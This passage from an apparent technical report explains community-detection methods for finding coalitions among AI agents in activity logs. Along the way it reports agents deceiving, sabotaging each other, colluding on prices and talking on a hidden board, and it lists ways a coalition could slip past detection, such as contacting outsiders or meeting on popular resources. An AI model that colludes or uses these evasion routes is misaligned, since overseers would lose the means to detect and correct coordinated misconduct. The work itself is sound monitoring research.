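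This γ is easier to interpret than the one in modularity because it is a threshold for density, the share of possible edges that exist. Merging two groups raises the score only if the density of edges between them is above γ. Two five-agent cliques joined by one edge have 1 of the 25 possible edges between them, a density of 0.04. Any γ between 0.04 and 1 therefore keeps them apart, however many edges the rest of the network has.

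Traag and colleagues call a score resolution-limit-free if it finds the same groups again when we analyse any subset of them alone. Modularity fails this test. If we take one of the merged pairs out of the ring of 30 cliques and maximise modularity on its ten nodes, the two cliques separate. The Constant Potts Model passes, and Traag and colleagues prove that few other sensible scores do.

The analyst still has to choose γ. In their tests, Traag and colleagues calculated it from the planted groups, as the midpoint between the density inside groups and the density outside them. An operator can't do this without already knowing the groups. Felipe and colleagues set γ to the density of the whole graph, a choice that had performed much worse in the 2011 tests. It also makes the threshold depend on the size of the network again, which the method was meant to avoid.

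The Constant Potts Model does better than modularity on the example with the loose group of 200. With γ at 0.05, it would keep the two cliques apart without halving the large group, though it would drop any member of that group with fewer than ten partners inside it. However, Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that it also failed on the networks with groups of 10 to 1,000 members, even with γ set to its best value. They suspect that any method that optimises one score for the whole network will have this problem. The Constant Potts Model also ignores degree, so an edge to an orchestrator that messages everybody counts as much as an edge between two agents that rarely message anyone.

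*Detecting communities using asymptotical surprise* (Traag, Aldecoa and Delvenne, 2015) studies an alternative to modularity, a score based on how unlikely it is that so many edges would fall inside the groups by chance. This score has almost no resolution limit, but it tends to find too many groups.

### High scores without groups

Modularity can also be high when there are no groups to find. Suppose 101 agents form a pipeline, a common design for systems of agents, in which each passes its work to the next. The graph is a chain of 100 edges with no natural place to cut it. Keeping the chain whole scores 0, while cutting it into ten pieces of about equal length scores about 0.81. The null-model term is smallest when there are many groups of equal total degree, so modularity favours equal pieces. *Bad Communities with High Modularity* (Kehagias and Pitsoulis, 2012) uses sets of separate chains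 to prove that a partition can score arbitrarily close to 1 while having almost nothing in common with the natural groups.

Random graphs have high-scoring partitions too. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. One of their examples has 200 nodes and an average degree of 4. If we divide such a graph into seven equal groups without looking at the edges, each group will contain about 8 edges. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups that some partition will typically have about 36 edges in each group, which gives it a modularity of about 0.5.

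They give an approximate formula for the highest modularity of a random graph with n nodes and average degree k:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n)(2/k)^(2/3)

For 80 agents, chance alone can produce a modularity score of 0.49 if each agent has four partners, or 0.27 if each has ten. Sparser graphs can reach higher scores by chance.

A modularity above 0.3 does not prove that a network has real groups, although many people use that threshold as a rule of thumb. Fortunato and Barthélemy, for example, wrote that a modularity above 0.3 to 0.4 is usually a clear sign of real groups. Networks with strong groups often score that high, as Newman and Girvan found, but so do sparse networks with none. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) describes a random graph with a partition that scores 0.391, and notes that false communities in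 a random graph can score higher than true communities in a structured one.

### Comparing with rewired graphs

A high modularity score can arise by chance, so it should be compared with the scores of random graphs. Guimerà and colleagues argue that researchers should always do this. Reichardt and Bornholdt likewise calculate the modularity expected of a random graph in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, and require real data to exceed it. A formula for idealised random graphs is only a rough guide, so analysts usually make random versions of their own graph by rewiring it.

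To rewire a graph, a program picks two edges at random, say from agent 1 to agent 2 and from agent 3 to agent 4, and swaps their ends, so that agent 1 now links to agent 4 and agent 3 to agent 2. It skips any swap that would link an agent to itself or duplicate an existing edge. After many swaps, every agent has the same degree as before, but any groups are gone. The analyst then maximises modularity on the rewired graph, using the same algorithm and number of runs as on the original, and repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times. If only a few of the rewired graphs score as high as the original, chance and the agents' degrees are a poor explanation for the original score.

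The analyst needs to search for the best partition of each rewired graph. If the analyst instead scores the original partition on the rewired graphs, the results will be close to zero, and almost any real graph will look impressive by comparison because its partition was chosen as the best of an enormous number.

A graph that passes this test is not random, but the test doesn't validate each of its groups. Suppose 200 agents stand in a ring and each exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on either side. Cutting the ring into about a dozen equal segments scores about 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for a random graph of the same size and degree, so the graph passes easily even though it has no groups. Shifting every boundary one place round the ring produces a different partition with the same score. A graph can also pass because of a single strong group, while the other groups in the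 partition arose by chance.

A graph that fails the test may still contain coalitions. Five agents in close contact add at most ten edges between themselves, which would hardly affect the score of a graph with thousands of edges. An auditor who cares about a particular group needs evidence about that group. For example, the auditor could check whether agents grouped together in one week's log still favour each other in the next week's. Groups that arose by chance should not persist, although agents that keep the same assigned tasks may go on favouring each other without forming a coalition.

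### Fitting a model of the network

Many network scientists now argue that searching for high modularity scores and then testing them is the wrong approach. They prefer inferential methods, which use an explicit model of how groups produce edges to find the groups that most probably produced the observed ones. The usual model is the stochastic block model, in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. Each pair of groups can have its own probability, so the model can also describe patterns other than dense clusters, such as workers that deal only with an orchestrator. A degree-corrected version allows nodes in the same group to have very different degrees.

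A model with more groups always fits at least as well, so inferential methods need to penalise complexity. One way is to count the bits needed to describe the network, and include groups only if they save more bits than it takes to describe them.

For example, the two teams of four agents from the previous section have 13 edges among 28 possible pairs. Without groups, identifying which 13 pairs have an edge takes about 25.2 bits. With the two teams, we need 7 bits to state who is in which team and 3.7 bits to state how many edges fall inside teams. All 12 pairs of teammates have an edge, so we only need another 4 bits to identify which of the 16 pairs across teams has the last edge. The total is 14.7 bits, so the groups are worth including.

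Now suppose that the eight agents still have 13 edges, but the best division into two groups of four leaves 9 edges inside the groups and 4 between them. Describing the edges with these groups takes 18.6 bits, plus the same 10.7 for the groups, or 29.3 altogether. The description is shorter without the groups. But the partition has a modularity of about 0.19, so anyone maximising modularity would divide the agents.

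Newman showed in *Community detection in networks* (2016) that maximising modularity is itself equivalent to fitting a restricted block model. In this model, the expected number of edges between agents i and j is the null-model figure, kᵢkⱼ/2L, multiplied by ω_in if they share a group and by ω_out if they don't. The logarithm of the probability of the observed graph, leaving out terms that don't depend on the groups, is then

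½ ln(ω_in/ω_out) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ/2L] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where γ = (ω_in − ω_out)/ln(ω_in/ω_out). The sum is the modularity formula without its constant factor, so the same partition maximises both. For the two teams, ω_in is 1.85 and ω_out is 0.15, which gives a γ of 0.68.

This is a more principled justification for modularity than the original one, and it provides the rule for choosing γ that earlier work lacked. It also shows that the method assumes every group exceeds the null model by the same factor, because the model has one ω_in for all groups. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) concludes that maximising modularity tends to find statistically similar groups, which fits the trouble it has with networks that contain both large and small groups. The rule for γ also requires ω_in and ω_out, which an analyst can only estimate from the groups. Critics add that the equivalence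 holds only if the groups have equal total degrees, and that choosing the partition that makes the graph most probable does not by itself penalise extra groups, so the method would still partition a random graph.

Inference also has limits. A block model treats each edge as an independent event, but agents' messages often depend on one another, as when agents reply, join the same thread or copy in a third agent. If the model is badly wrong, its groups may be wrong too. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 methods, cites a theorem that no method can be best on all networks, but some methods can still be better than others for a given purpose. For an operator who wants to claim that agents favour one another, a method that can report that there are no groups is the better choice.

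### Modularity as a description

Defenders of modularity can reply that a partition need not explain how the network arose. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, argue that people look for communities for different reasons and should choose a method that suits their purpose. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in their user guide *Community detection in networks*, call the problem ill-defined because researchers do not agree on what a community is.

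Advocates of inference accept that description is sometimes enough. To tell when it is, they suggest asking whether the conclusions would be any less useful if the network turned out to be random. Suppose an operator wants to divide 1,000 agents among ten human reviewers so that as few conversations as possible cross between reviewers. A partition with few edges between groups is useful here even if the groups arose by chance. The same holds if the operator wants to know which links to cut to stop a malicious instruction from spreading.

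The answer is different for an auditor who reports that six agents prefer to work with each other. If the graph were random, that statement would be false, even though the edges among the six would be just as real. The same applies to any claim that agents form a coalition. Using modularity to choose which logs to read first is an intermediate case, because a false group only wastes some reading time. This seems a fair use of the method, as long as nobody treats a group's place on the list as evidence against its members. It doesn't help find coalitions that have been merged into larger groups, because they never appear on the list.

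### Groups too faint to find

Some groups are real but impossible to find from the graph, whatever the method. Suppose a large network has two equal groups, and each agent has on average a partners in its own group and b in the other. If a is only slightly larger than b, the random variation in who deals with whom hides the difference. *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) showed that the change from detectable to undetectable is sudden. For two equal groups in a large, sparse network, detection requires

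(a − b)² > a + b

For groups to be detectable, an agent with 4 partners on average must have more than 3 of them in its own group. With 16 partners, it must have more than 10, and with 100, more than 55. Below these thresholds, even a method given the exact model and unlimited computing time can't do better than guessing. In a graph of 80 agents, the change at the threshold is more gradual, but the difficulty is the same.

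*The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (Moore, 2017) describes a zone that can exist above this threshold, where the groups are detectable in principle but finding them probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Fast algorithms succeed only above a second, higher threshold.

Groups are much easier to detect in dense networks. In *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model*, Chen and Hero (2014) analysed the spectral method for modularity on two large groups with internal edge probabilities p₁ and p₂. The method finds the groups if the probability of an edge between them is below √(p₁p₂), whatever their relative sizes. For example, if 40 per cent of the possible edges exist in one group and 10 per cent in the other, the limit is 20 per cent. The method can therefore find the groups even when members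 of the looser one are more likely to connect with outsiders than with each other.

Members of a coalition could stay below the detectability threshold by contacting enough outsiders. If every agent in a large network has 16 partners, 9 of them in its own half, the agents favour their own side, but no algorithm could recover the two halves from the edges alone.

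## How do tool calls, messages and shared files become a network?

An analyst who builds a graph from agents' logs has to decide which events count as edges, how much weight to give each one, and how many to expect if there were no coalition. These decisions matter because edges can record very different kinds of relationship. The members of Zachary's karate club chose their friends, and the friendships lasted long enough for an anthropologist to record them. A call to a search tool lasts about a second, and an agent may make it only because its task requires a search. Modularity maximisation runs equally well on both kinds of edge, but a community of friends supports very different conclusions from a community of tool users.

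### What a log contains

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging what agents do, has separate names for invoking an agent and executing a tool, and fields that identify the agent and the conversation. Recording message text is optional, so a log that follows the defaults shows who called what but leaves out the text.

The identifiers determine what counts as a node. If an operator runs five copies of an agent under one identifier, the copies become a single node with all their edges, unless the analyst separates them by conversation.

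Many logs contain less than this. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), which diagnoses failures in systems of agents, notes that frameworks such as AutoGen and LangGraph use different logging formats and may not record which agents are connected. When they don't, the analyst has to infer the connections from what the agents did.

### Six kinds of edge

A message is the most direct evidence of contact between two agents, but it doesn't show that the recipient read it, agreed with it or acted on it. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua*, where agents need energy to survive, two agents stole energy from each other and then traded warnings about it. A graph of messages would link them just as it would link two agents planning a joint project. The vote-matching edges that Del Giudice and colleagues used come closer to measuring influence. But they count matches without dividing by the number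 of contacts, so a pair that talked often could have a heavy edge without much influence on each other.

Researchers who study business processes already treat delegation as an edge. They measure the "handover of work", which *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) defines as the number of times one person passes work to another. *Cancer Research UK Drug Discovery Process Mining* (2018) distinguishes this from subcontracting, where the person who gave out the work follows it up afterwards. A pipeline of agents produces handovers, while an orchestrator that gives out subtasks and collects the results produces something that resembles subcontracting. Both show that one agent's work depends on another's, but they are weak evidence of a coalition because the operator or the orchestrator usually decides who works with whom.

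An agent can also call another agent as a tool, and the log may then list the called agent with tools such as the calculator and the web browser. If the analyst treats it as a tool too, two agents that call it will be linked to each other through a shared tool, but not to the agent that did work for them. Counting it as an agent fixes this, but calls to a translation agent that everybody uses are still as little evidence of a coalition as calls to a search tool.

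Two agents that use the same tool may be unaware of each other. In business research, the closest equivalent to a network of agents linked by shared tools is the "similar task" network, which links people who do the same kinds of work. *RapidProM* (2017), a paper on log-analysis software, interprets the clusters in one such network as groups that carry out different sets of activities. Clusters of agents with the same tools are likewise good evidence of a division of labour, but they are poor evidence that the agents in a cluster coordinate.

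A shared file or page is more informative than a shared tool, because one agent can read what another wrote. It matters who wrote and who read. Two agents that read the same manual have no more contact than two users of a search tool, but an agent that reads another's notes has received information from it. In *TerraLingua*, one agent left path markers that others later used to find their way and gather food. Another left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others out of its path. An edge between writer and reader would not distinguish the helpful markers from the false warning.

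Edits to the same file can also be a sign that coordination has failed. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one code repository. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Counting edits to the same file would have put heavy edges between them while they were getting in each other's way.

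Anthropic measured file sharing more carefully in its game-building experiment. For each agent, it averaged the proportion of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent's own share was larger. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes while sharing hardly any files. Sonnet 5 also had a high merge rate, but its agents shared much more code. A graph of shared files could therefore be sparse because the agents had divided the work cleanly.

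Closeness in time, such as two agents acting within the same second, is the weakest kind of edge. In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note that neighbouring calls in a log may be unrelated, and that a call may depend on a result from many steps earlier. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a job queue set up programs that polled it 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. A rule linking agents that acted within a second of each other would have linked all of them.

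A better edge would record that one agent used another's output. Wu and colleagues reconstruct such dependencies by searching the arguments of each call for identifiers, file names or web addresses that an earlier call returned. They keep these exact matches separate from weaker ones, such as a shared search term, which a language model helps to check. The method is still largely untested, though they have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs as a first benchmark. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts agents to state which earlier outputs they are relying on. This works for its purpose of tracing honest mistakes, but colluding agents could leave one another out of their statements.

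### Adding the edges together

An analyst with several kinds of edge can combine them into one graph. *TerraLingua* adds up the time agents spend near each other, messages, parentage, energy transfers and exchanged objects, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Theft and other conflicts start with negative weights, but the analysis drops the minus signs before looking for communities, so both cooperation and conflict count as social ties. This is reasonable for studying a society but a serious problem for finding coalitions, because two agents that keep robbing each other look like close partners.

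The edges also accumulate over the whole simulation, which can last 3,000 time steps, while no agent lives more than 100. A community can therefore contain agents that were never alive at the same time. *TerraLingua* compares this to a human community that outlives its members, but agents that never coexisted could coordinate only through what the earlier ones left behind.

The coefficients can change which communities are found. In the eight-agent example used earlier to explain modularity, raising the weight of one edge from 1 to 4 put two go-betweens in a community of their own. An analyst who counts a shared file as four messages could create a community in the same way. It is safer to build a separate graph for each kind of edge and see which groups appear in more than one.

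### From shared tools to links between agents

For shared tools and files, the log links each agent to the things it used rather than directly to other agents. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing companies' agent systems, includes such links in a graph of agents, tools and documents. If every edge joins an agent to something it used, the graph is bipartite, meaning that it has two types of node and every edge joins one type to the other.

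Projection is the usual way to turn this into a network of agents. It removes the tools and files and links any two agents that used the same one. A tool with k users produces k(k − 1)/2 edges between agents, so the most popular tools dominate the network. A file shared by three agents adds 3 edges, while a search tool shared by a thousand adds 499,500.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, faced this problem with Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Their data had 12,039 links between 10,191 agents and the forums they posted in. The projection had about 32 million edges, mainly because of a single general forum, which they compare to a town square. They describe three ways to weight the projection:

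- Count the items that two agents share, so that each item adds 1 to the edge between them.
- Divide each item's contribution by k − 1, where k is the number of agents that used it. The item then adds exactly 1 to the strength of each of its users.
- Divide each item's contribution by the number of pairs among its users, k(k − 1)/2. Each item then adds 1 to the total weight of the graph, however many agents used it.

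Suppose ten agents share a search tool, and three of them also share a file. With raw counts, the search tool gives all 45 pairs an edge of weight 1, and the file raises three of those edges to 2, for a total weight of 48. If we put those three agents in one group and the other seven in another, edges within the groups have a weight of 27, or 0.563 of the total. The null model predicts 0.549, so Q is only 0.014.

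Dividing by k − 1 reduces the weight of each edge from the search tool to 1/9 and each edge from the file to 1/2. The total weight is now 6.5, of which 64.1 per cent falls inside the groups, compared with an expected 50.3 per cent, so the same split has a modularity of 0.138. The table also shows the results when a thousand agents share the search tool instead of ten.

| Weighting | Edge from the search tool (ten agents) | Edge from the file | Q, ten agents | Q, 1,000 agents |
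| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count of shared items | 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.000006 |
| Divided by k − 1 | 1/9 | 1/2 | 0.138 | 0.006 |
| Divided by number of pairs | 1/45 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.497 |

In the ten-agent case, splitting off the three agents is the best partition under all three weightings. With raw counts, though, its score is so low that small differences in what the other agents used could easily make a different partition score higher. The other group is also misleading, because its seven agents share only the search tool.

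Dividing by k − 1 or by the number of pairs gives more weight to rarely used items, on the assumption that sharing them means more. Price and colleagues argue that posting in the same five-member forum is stronger evidence of a relationship than posting in the same 5,000-member one. This is usually right, but an item can also have few users by accident. Suppose that, instead of three agents sharing a file, two agents happened to open the same obscure help page. With the k − 1 weighting, splitting off those two would score 0.148, slightly more than the three agents score for sharing the file.

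Price and colleagues use the k − 1 weighting by default. They find that dividing by the number of pairs hides too much of the difference between agents that share several forums and agents that share one. They also record only whether an agent posted in a forum, not how often. An analyst of tool calls might do the same, since a program that polls a queue 30 times a second would otherwise outweigh everything else.

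Another option is to delete the search tool. In the ten-agent example, this leaves only the three edges created by the file. They all fall inside one group, so splitting off the three agents scores 0, and no other partition scores higher. The group is now easier to see, because only its members have edges, but the modularity score doesn't reflect this. If three of the other agents shared a second file, the two groups would score 0.5.

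Deletion works better in a large deployment with many small groups, though it can discard most of the agents. When Price and colleagues removed every forum with more than 100 members, only 804 agents remained. Deletion also needs a cut-off for how many agents can share a resource before it is removed, and a coalition could hide by meeting somewhere popular enough to be deleted.

### Keeping the tools in the graph

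Projection loses information, because three agents that share one file can produce the same triangle as three agents where each pair shares a different file. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) avoids this problem by dividing agents and tools into communities together.

The ordinary null model is unsuitable for this because it predicts edges between two agents or between two tools, which a bipartite graph cannot have. As *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) explains, those impossible edges add meaningless negative terms to the score and can produce misleading groups. Barber's null model allows edges only between an agent and a tool. If agent i uses kᵢ tools, tool j has dⱼ users, and the graph has L edges in total, the expected number of edges between them is kᵢdⱼ/L. The score is

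Q = (1/L) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢdⱼ/L] δ(gᵢ, hⱼ)

where i runs over agents and j over tools, gᵢ is the agent's group and hⱼ is the tool's.

The ten-agent example has 13 edges, ten to the search tool and three to the file. The best partition puts the three agents with the file and the other seven with the search tool. Ten of the 13 edges fall inside these groups, a share of 0.769. The expected share is (6 × 3 + 7 × 10)/169, or 0.521, so Q is 0.249. This score isn't comparable with those in the table, which come from a different null model. The advantage over projection is that the analyst can see what connects each group, which is the file for the three agents and only the search tool for the other seven.

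*Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves that finding the best partition is NP-hard, as it is for ordinary modularity. Barber's own algorithm relies on the fact that grouping the agents is easy once the tools are grouped, and vice versa. Starting with groups of tools, it puts each agent in the group where that agent has the largest surplus of edges. It then regroups the tools in the same way, using the new groups of agents, and alternates between the two steps.

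Barber's method also makes assumptions that agents' logs may not meet. It puts each tool in exactly one community, so the search tool belongs with the seven agents even though the other three use it too. It also can't find more communities than there are nodes of the less numerous type, so eighty agents that share four tools can form at most four communities, however they behave. The method therefore suits files and web pages better than a short list of tools. The null model also assumes that any agent might use any tool. If permissions prevent the finance agents from opening the engineering files, the two departments will appear as communities because of the permissions alone.

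Fortunato's review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes an alternative from Guimerà and colleagues that groups only the agents, so a popular tool doesn't have to be assigned to one group. The method compares the number of items that agents share with the number expected by chance, but it still doesn't account for permissions.

### Communities that the operator designed

Assigned work produces communities in the same way as permissions do. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and then creates several agents to carry it out in parallel. Suppose an operator runs ten of these systems, all the same size, with no contact between them. Modularity maximisation finds ten communities, with a modularity score of 0.9, but each is a team that the software set up.

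Barber argues that a null model should include whatever constraints we know about. For agents, the assigned workflow is often known. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, survey systems whose developers define tasks, teams and communication as explicit graphs. One way to use such a graph is to replace the null-model term in the modularity formula with the traffic that the workflow predicts:

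Q = (1/2L) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the predicted traffic between agents i and j, scaled so that the predicted and observed totals match. Only traffic beyond what the assignment predicts then raises the score. This construction follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tested it on agents' logs.

Suppose eight agents work in two teams, agents 1 to 4 and agents 5 to 8. The workflow calls for ten messages between each pair of teammates and one between each pair of agents in different teams, 136 in all. The log matches this, except that agents 3 and 4 each exchanged six messages with agent 5 and six with agent 6, instead of one with each, which brings the total to 156. Ordinary modularity is still highest for the two assigned teams, at 0.269, so maximising it does not reveal the extra messages.

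To use the workflow as the null model, we multiply its predictions by 156/136. It then predicts 11.5 messages between each pair of teammates, slightly more than the ten they exchanged, and 1.1 between each pair of agents in different teams. Only the pairs linking agents 3 and 4 with agents 5 and 6 exchanged more messages than predicted. The best partition puts these four agents in one group and each other agent in its own group, with a score of 0.106. The two assigned teams score −0.113.

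The standard Louvain and Leiden programs use a null model based on degrees. GenLouvain, the version of Louvain used in *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks*, can instead take the differences Aᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ directly.

Finding W is harder. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, represents a system's design as a table with a 1 wherever information flows from one agent to another and a 0 elsewhere. The table shows which channels are permitted but not how much traffic to expect on them. An operator could estimate the volume from many earlier runs of the same workflow, but if a coalition was already active in those runs, its traffic becomes part of the baseline. The same happens if the operator has no record of the workflow and infers it from the log under investigation. Where the table has a 0, even a single message counts as excess, so the analyst would probably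 want to allow a small amount of traffic between every pair of agents.

Excess traffic within a group may have an innocent explanation. Agents 3 to 6 might have been fixing a fault that affected both teams. The method can also miss a coalition whose members already work together, because they can use their assigned channels without adding any traffic. Ma and colleagues list reciprocal approval, in which agents sign off one another's requests, among the risks for companies. If the workflow already has two agents review each other's work, the number of reviews will look normal.

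### Edges that never reach the graph

Changing the weights or null model can't recover an interaction that is missing from the log. An operator's log covers the operator's own systems, but agents sometimes communicate elsewhere, as OpenAI's did on their hidden board. Visits to an outside page may still appear as web browser calls. If the log records the tool's name but not the address, visits to a hidden board look the same as visits to any other page.

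Even operators that record every channel may not keep every record, because busy systems often store only a sample of their logs. OpenTelemetry's draft lists the fields that help to decide what to sample. Random sampling doesn't favour any group, but it makes groups harder to detect. In a large network with two equal groups, where each agent has 11 partners in its own group and 5 in the other, the groups are above the detectability threshold from the previous section, because (11 − 5)² = 36 is more than 11 + 5 = 16. If the log keeps each edge with probability p, the condition becomes 36p > 16. When p is below about 44 per cent, the groups still exist, but no algorithm can find them from the edges that remain.

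Agents can also coordinate by changing something that others will see. Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator and no way to send messages. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, and any agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. A message graph of this system has no edges. A graph that links agents when they write to the same file also misses this coordination, because the task files are meant to keep two agents from taking the same task. Linking every agent that used the folder would connect all 16 equally.

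A shared environment can connect agents that aren't coordinating. In a scenario from Ma and colleagues, five service agents deal with the same customer one after another. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, and their combined payments exceed the company's cap. The agents affect one another through the customer's payment history and don't need to exchange messages. An analyst could link agents that paid the same customer, but the graph would be the same if the total had stayed under the cap.

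In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. In some runs, they later agreed to a truce through notes left in files. A graph that links agents when they use the same machine would connect all three during both the sabotage and the truce.

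The rival sellers that matched prices through a public listings board present the same difficulty. If every seller reads the board, projection links every pair with equal weight, and no partition of such a graph scores above 0, whether all, some or none of the sellers are colluding. An analyst could instead link sellers whose prices move together, but sellers that have the same costs and run on the same model might change their prices together without colluding.

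## What goes wrong when interactions run one way?

Most edges in a log of agents' activity have a direction. For example, a supervisor delegates a task to a worker, an agent calls a tool, or one agent comments on another's post. Suppose a supervisor gives tasks to ten agents, and elsewhere in the deployment ten agents send reports to a single hub. If we ignore direction, both are the same star, with one agent in the middle and ten edges. But a malicious instruction that reached the supervisor could spread to ten agents in one step, while one that reached the hub could not spread along these edges.

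Malliaros and Vazirgiannis (2013), in *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks*, found that most people who look for groups in directed networks drop the directions, which turns every one-way contact into a mutual one. This would do little harm if most contact were mutual, but on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, reciprocity (the fraction of directed edges matched by an edge in the opposite direction) is only about 1 per cent.

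An analyst who keeps the directions has to decide which way each edge should point, and this isn't always obvious. When one agent reads another's notes, the reader acts, but the information travels from the writer to the reader. A tool call sends a request one way and usually brings a result back.

### Modularity with directions

Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, replaced each node's degree with two numbers. An agent's out-degree, kᵢᵒᵘᵗ, is the number of edges it sends, and its in-degree, kᵢⁱⁿ, is the number it receives. In a graph with m directed edges, the score is

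Q = (1/m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢᵒᵘᵗ kⱼⁱⁿ/m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if there is an edge from agent i to agent j, and 0 otherwise. The null model again cuts every edge in half and ties the loose ends together at random, but it now ties outgoing ends only to incoming ones. There are m incoming ends, so each of agent i's outgoing ends is tied to agent j with probability kⱼⁱⁿ/m. As before, the formula also has a version that adds up groups. If group c has L_c internal edges, sends K_cᵒᵘᵗ edges in total and receives K_cⁱⁿ, then

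Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − K_cᵒᵘᵗ K_cⁱⁿ/m²]

Leicht and Newman made the change because an edge can be more surprising in one direction than in the other. Suppose a log has 100 edges. An orchestrator sends ten of them and receives two, while an archive agent sends one and receives eight. The null model predicts 10 × 8/100 = 0.8 edges from the orchestrator to the archive agent, so an edge there is unsurprising. It predicts 1 × 2/100 = 0.02 edges in the opposite direction. An edge from an agent that rarely sends to one that rarely receives should therefore count for more. In the formula, the term for an edge from the archive agent to the orchestrator is 0.98, compared with 0.2 for an edge the other way.

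They tested directed modularity on an artificial network of 32 nodes in two groups of 16. Every pair of nodes had the same chance of an edge, but edges between the groups tended to point from the first group to the second. Ordinary modularity could not find the groups because it ignores edge direction, which was all that distinguished them. The directed version put all but one node in the right group. On a real network of 1,225 political blogs, both versions separated conservative from liberal blogs well.

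### Three senders and three receivers

Suppose that three agents each send a message to the same three others, and nobody sends anything else. The senders might be endorsing the same three proposals. They have the same role and the same targets, so an investigator would probably want a method that groups them together.

Directed modularity can't do this, because every partition of the graph scores exactly 0. There are nine edges. Each sender has an out-degree of 3 and an in-degree of 0, and each receiver has the reverse. For a sender i and a receiver j, the bracket in the formula is

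Aᵢⱼ − kᵢᵒᵘᵗ kⱼⁱⁿ/m = 1 − (3 × 3)/9 = 0

For every other ordered pair (i, j), there is no edge, and either i sends nothing or j receives nothing, so the bracket is 0 − 0. All the brackets are therefore zero, and the sum is zero for every partition.

The same proof works for any number of senders that all contact the same receivers. The supervisor is one sender with ten receivers, and the hub is one receiver with ten senders, so every partition of either star scores 0.

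Ordinary modularity does worse on the six agents. It gives the division into senders and receivers a score of −0.5, the lowest possible.

Contact among the senders helps less than one might expect. If each of the three also messages the other two, the graph has 15 edges. Any partition that separates the senders then scores below 0, but keeping them together scores only 0, wherever we put the receivers. This is because all 15 edges start with the senders, so the null model expects as many messages among the senders as there actually are.

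The scores are no longer all zero if the six agents are part of a larger deployment. Suppose the senders stop messaging each other and 91 more edges connect agents outside the six. Putting all six agents in one group now adds 9/100 − 81/10,000, or about 0.082, to the score, while a group of only the three senders adds nothing. Maximising directed modularity would therefore put the senders and their targets in one community, which is a serious mistake if the senders are a coalition and the receivers are its victims.

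### Why reversing an edge can make no difference

Kim, Son and Jeong (2009), in *LinkRank*, argue that the directed formula doesn't do what Leicht and Newman designed it to do. If agents i and j share a group, the sum includes the brackets for both i to j and j to i. The orchestrator and the archive agent therefore contribute 1 − 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.18 whichever way the edge points, so the surprising edge has no more effect on the score than the predictable one. This holds the agents' in-degrees and out-degrees fixed, as Kim and colleagues do in their own example.

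Reversing every edge in a graph also leaves the score of every partition unchanged. Leicht and Newman write Aᵢⱼ for an edge from j to i, while *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives the formula for edges from i to j, as here. A program that confuses the two conventions still returns the correct Q.

How, then, did the directed formula find the two groups of 16? Kim and colleagues use an identity that compares it with ordinary modularity:

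Q_directed = Q_undirected + (1/4m²) Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Δᵢ is the number of edges that agent i sends minus the number it receives. The extra term is larger when a partition groups net senders with each other and net receivers with each other. In Leicht and Newman's artificial network, the first group sent more edges than it received, and the second did the reverse. Ordinary modularity differed little between partitions, so the extra term determined the result.

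For the three senders and three receivers, the extra term is +0.5, which cancels the −0.5 from ordinary modularity. Unlike these groups, Leicht and Newman's also had edges between their own members. Directed modularity can therefore detect that a group mostly sends, but only if its members also interact with each other and the other group sends something too.

### Following a random walker

Kim and colleagues propose a different score, based on a walker that follows the graph's edges in their direction, choosing at random where there is more than one. The walker can get stuck, for example at a worker that never sends anything, so they borrow a fix from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. At each step, the walker follows an edge with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. At a node with no outgoing edges, it always jumps.

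Over a long walk, the walker spends a fixed share of its time at each node. If πᵢ is this share for agent i and Gᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j in one step, the LinkRank of the pair is Lᵢⱼ = πᵢGᵢⱼ, the share of all steps that go from i to j. The score is

Q_LR = Σᵢⱼ [Lᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The random-walk version of modularity is high when the walker stays inside groups more often than it would if each step were independent of the one before. On an undirected graph without jumps, it equals ordinary modularity.

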